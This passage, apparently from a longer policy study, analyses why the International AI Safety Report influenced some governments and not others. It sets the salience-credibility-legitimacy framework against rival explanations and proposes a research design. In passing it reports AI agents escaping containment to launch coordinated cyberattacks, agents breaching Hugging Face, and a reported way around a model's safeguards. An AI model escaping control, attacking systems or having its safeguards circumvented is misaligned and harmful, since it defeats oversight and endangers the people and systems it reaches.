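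Their criteria explain some things about AI better than the original three. The OECD's definition of an AI system was ready to use, and the EU and the US Congress used it. The Safety Report makes no recommendations, so officials have to work out how to apply it. But applicability doesn't explain the main gap in influence. The Global Partnership on AI's paper on safety institutes, *Assuring AI in 2025*, was little known but made many usable proposals, and it still seems to have changed nothing. In that case, the lack of anyone waiting to make the decision matters more than how easy the advice was to use.

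### Repeated interaction as a fourth attribute

Other researchers wanted to add to the framework instead of replacing it. *Adding ‘iterativity’ to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy* (Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues, 2015) notes that bodies linking science and policy could work hard on all three attributes and still lack impact or be dismissed. It proposes a fourth attribute, "iterativity", meaning continuous exchange in several directions between scientists, policymakers and society. It also draws on work on biodiversity to list 14 features and lessons that explain how such bodies fare.

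The proposal has some merit. The Nebraska groundwater model took decades of conversation, and nobody could have judged it from one report. Another advantage, perhaps unintended, is that an outsider can measure part of what the proposal describes before knowing whether a policy changed, by counting records of meetings, drafts and replies to questions.

Repeated contact does not fit the AI cases well as an explanation, though. The Global Partnership on AI had standing working groups, annual summits and four years of contact with its member governments. The Safety Report's interim version had only a few months of contact with governments, yet the leaders at Seoul promised to use it. If repeated contact were the missing factor, the partnership should have done better. Perhaps its contact was with officials who had no decisions to make, but in that case salience again explains the difference.

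Repeated interaction also may not belong beside salience, credibility and legitimacy. Those three are judgements about an assessment, while interaction is something people do that may change those judgements. Five meetings with a group might raise or lower a minister's trust in it. The framework would be tidier if it treated interaction as a cause of the other three. Adding a fourth attribute when the first three fail to explain a case also makes the framework harder to refute, because a fifth could be added to explain the next failure.

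### Four other explanations for the Safety Report's success

The Global Environmental Assessment project's diagram has a box for changes unrelated to an assessment. At least four factors that belong wholly or partly in that box could explain the modest success of the Safety Report.

Britain's interests as a summit host may explain why summit texts named the report. Britain commissioned it, supplied its secretariat and needed a concrete result from the Bletchley summit. If this was the main cause, summit texts should name the report when Britain helps to run the summit and not otherwise, whatever the signatories think of it. The texts fit this pattern. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where leaders and ministers both named the report. France and India ran the next two, and neither final text mentions it. France, Germany and Italy had all signed the Seoul leaders' text, and they seem unlikely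 to have come to think much less of the report's science or fairness in the following nine months.

Three summits are very few, and each host also brought a different agenda, which affects salience. The Global Partnership on AI is a further problem for the host explanation. It had Canada and France behind it and a summit every year, so a willing host is evidently not enough. But the host explanation predicts something the framework doesn't, which is that if Britain stopped running the secretariat, the report should lose attention even if the writers, the panel and the quality of the text stayed the same.

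Public alarm after ChatGPT could also explain why some reports shaped policy. If it does, alarm should help all reports on the subject that frightens people, even poor ones, and its effects should fade as the fear does. If the framework is right, the success of reports published in the same month should depend on how their users judge them. The record from 2023 and 2024 favours the framework, because the Global Partnership on AI published throughout that period and gained little influence. Defenders of the alarm explanation could fairly reply that most of the Partnership's work was about something less frightening, but they would then be accepting that scope matters.

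A second wave of alarm in 2026 allows another check on whether alarm makes governments turn to assessments. In September, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described "a moment of global awakening" after AI agents had escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. If alarm has that effect, the Safety Report's second edition should have been in demand that autumn. Governments did act, but American policy in those months, described below, suggests that frightened officials can act without first reading a review of the evidence.

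**Authors who also advise governments.** Bengio chaired a working group for the EU code of practice, and two of the second edition's writers led the writing of California's report. If influence comes through such roles, the writers' ideas should appear in the policies they work on, whether or not anyone else involved has read the report. These should include ideas that the report does not contain.

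The Security Council speech offers a way to tell the two apart. Bengio asked for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. He also wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it. The Safety Report doesn't recommend policies, so a government that adopts this package will be following Bengio, its chair, rather than the report. He didn't mention the report or the UN scientific panel that he co-chairs. He may have been protecting both, since quoting a neutral review in support of licensing would make it look less neutral, but the case he made to the fifteen governments rested on recent incidents and the companies' own admissions.

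**Fit with what governments already wanted** is the hardest of the four to separate from the framework, because a report that supports a government's plans is likely to seem salient to it. The two explanations differ when a finding is relevant but unwelcome. If a minister is about to spend a billion on a scheme, a finding that the scheme won't work is highly salient. Under the framework, such a report could change the minister's mind, but if governments only use what suits them, it will be ignored.

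The Safety Report has produced at least one finding of this kind. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than a certain amount of computing power to train it. The First Key Update attributed much of the recent progress to factors other than training compute. If the European Commission revised its threshold and its internal drafts referred to the update, that would be better evidence for the framework than any number of perfunctory citations. Other researchers had made the same point, however, so the drafts would be stronger evidence of the update's influence than the revision itself.

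Fit also predicts that a new government will respond differently to the same report. There is a fairly good comparison for testing this.

### The same report in Brussels and Washington

The first full edition and the process that produced it were the same for EU and US federal policymakers, who received it on the same day in January 2025. The EU and the US each had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, and American companies and universities were, if anything, more involved than European ones.

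In Brussels, the drafters of the code of practice were still working, and the AI Act's duty to consider international approaches gave them a reason to read the report even if they disliked it. In Washington, the new administration was nine days old. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, it made opposition to AI regulation central to its policy and rescinded Biden-era requirements.

The distance had grown by the second edition. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the rejection of global governance as part of the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office and led the American delegation, recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice President Vance had sought in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to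 opportunity". The summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk found consistent with the administration's positions. American officials endorsed this declaration, which matched their existing views, so they did not object to international texts as such.

In the framework's terms, the Safety Report was salient in Brussels and not in Washington. That is true, but it leaves out the causes, which were a European law and an American election. The change in the American position over time shows this more clearly. In May 2024 an American president joined the leaders who intended to use the report to guide their policies. By February 2026 the American nominee was no longer on the panel. The later edition was more careful about numbers and had more outside reviewers, but the election result alone would probably have led to a correct guess about its reception in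 Washington, whereas the changes in the report alone would have led to a wrong one.

A serious weakness of this comparison is that there is little proof the report influenced the EU either. The code's drafters never named the report in the safety chapter. Brussels and Washington differed in the opportunity for influence, and perhaps in how closely people read the report. The evidence is also consistent with the report having changed nothing in either place.

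### American policy in 2026

In June 2026 the American government started to act on the Safety Report's main subject, so the framework can't explain the government's indifference to the report as a loss of concern about dangerous AI.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes in terms of innovation, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The order set up a voluntary process for the government to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that it also told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. So the government wanted evidence about general-purpose AI and decided to produce it itself, in secret. The Brennan Center (2026) read the order as an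 attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with a recognition that it had to get involved.

Ten days later the government went much further. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it had to switch both off for every customer. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models could do the same thing.

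ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Neither that account nor Anthropic's mentions an international assessment. Anthropic had a strong incentive to make the evidence look weak, and the government may have known more than it told the company. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns.

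It would be a bit unfair to criticize the Safety Report for having no visible part in this. Its second edition appeared in February, and Anthropic released Fable to the public in the week of the export-control directive. Officials can learn from a review how well safeguards work in general, but not whether a particular trick on a new model is dangerous. The agencies had a specific claim about a specific product, which was probably more salient than anything a hundred experts could have written four months earlier.

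This points to a gap in the framework. A subject can become urgent without assessments of it becoming more useful, because officials may have other information to use. Clark and colleagues treated competition from other information as only a speculative factor, and they left confidential advice out of their study. That exclusion seems a sensible way to keep a study of environmental problems manageable, but it leaves out the evidence that apparently mattered most in American AI policy in 2026.

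The government's evidence also influenced policy even though those it affected didn't see it as legitimate. Anthropic complained that the action was not part of a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how the administration reportedly finished its framework for vetting models in early August but declined to publish it. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). This doesn't strictly contradict the salience, credibility and legitimacy framework, since the officials who used the evidence presumably found it fair enough. But a government with export controls doesn't have to persuade a company, so legitimacy matters most to assessors without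 such power, like Bengio's group.

Because the vetting framework is secret, outsiders cannot check what evidence its designers used. They may have read the Safety Report's chapters on cyberattacks and safeguards carefully. This possibility means we cannot rule out that the report influenced the framework, but it is not evidence that it did.

The third American decision was more public. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the accord's standards included protections against unintended access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns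 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The UN scientific panel had published its brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents eight days before the accord. The accord's attention to unintended access is weak evidence of the panel's influence, because the breach was already famous and could have prompted both documents. The rest of the accord seems to follow the administration's existing preferences, since American officials in New Delhi had backed voluntary, industry-led measures seven months before. My best guess is that the incidents explain the accord's timing and those preferences explain its form, which leaves little for an assessment to explain.

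The frontier AI bills before Congress may be a fairer test. An official drafting an urgent order doesn't have to explain where an idea came from, whereas legislators often list findings at the start of a bill, call witnesses and publish successive drafts. Citing the Safety Report in those findings would be weak evidence of its influence, because after the summer's events the sponsors would already have known that AI agents could cause trouble. A distinctive definition or test taken from the report would be stronger evidence, particularly if it replaced different wording in an earlier draft, as happened with the California report. Even then, the assessment would have changed federal law only if the bill passed.

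### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers can avoid the circularity by recording what users think of an assessment before anyone knows what those users will do with it. The UN scientific panel's next annual report, due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, would be a convenient place to start. Researchers could do the same for the next edition of the Safety Report and an OECD review.

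Researchers testing the framework would begin with decisions instead of reports. Before the reports are published, they might choose 40 governments and list the choices about AI that each expects to make in the following year. Half could have a nominee on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, and each of these could be paired with a government that has no nominee but is otherwise similar, as Kenya and Ghana are. Within a few weeks of publication, officials working on those decisions would score each report's salience, credibility and legitimacy. The researchers would also have to say in advance what score counts as too low, because otherwise they could move the threshold later to make the results fit the framework.

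A year later, a second team that had not seen the scores would use drafts, minutes and interviews to judge whether any of the reports had changed a decision. This follows Belcher and colleagues' advice to measure perceptions and outcomes separately. The rival causes also need to be measured separately, as in the table.

| Possible cause | What to record before publication | Result that would support it |
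|---|---|---|
| Salience, credibility and legitimacy | Officials' scores, with minimums fixed in advance | Reports below a minimum change nothing, even with a strong sponsor |
| Host government | Who pays, who supplies staff and who hosts the next summit | Influence follows the sponsor, whatever the scores |
| Public alarm | Polls and the amount of news coverage | All reports on the feared subject gain together |
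| Authors who advise governments | Contributors' other jobs and published opinions | Governments adopt the authors' ideas, including ones missing from the report |
| Fit with existing policy | Each government's stated plans | Governments use only the findings that agree with those plans |

If a government scored a report well below its minimum for legitimacy and then changed a law because of it, that would be strong evidence against the framework. Such a case could turn up in this study, but almost certainly not in one that starts from famous successes.

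Forty governments is still a small sample for testing seven possible causes, the three attributes and the four rivals. There are fewer than six governments for each cause, and several of the causes will be correlated. For example, a host with money tends to hold its summit when the public is worried. No statistical method will fully separate the effects of such causes, so the researchers would have to reconstruct some of the decisions in detail.

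An experiment could help with part of the problem. The OECD's four scenarios of AI progress appear both in its own paper and in the Safety Report, so a researcher could truthfully present the same two pages as coming from either. The study could involve 400 officials in countries with a nominee on the panel, split in half in three independent ways. Half would see the OECD's name on the pages, and the rest would see the Safety Report's. Half would read that someone from their own country had commented on the Safety Report. Half would receive the pages before an exercise in dividing up a budget, and the rest would receive them after a first attempt at it. This makes eight versions with 50 officials each, but each of the three comparisons can use all 400, with 200 on each side.

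Officials dividing an imaginary budget don't face the electoral pressure that ministers do, and a real report has far more to it than a name and a date. The experiment also wouldn't test the effects of hosts or alarm. It would be cheap, though, and could show whether the name on the cover affects how people respond to identical scenarios.
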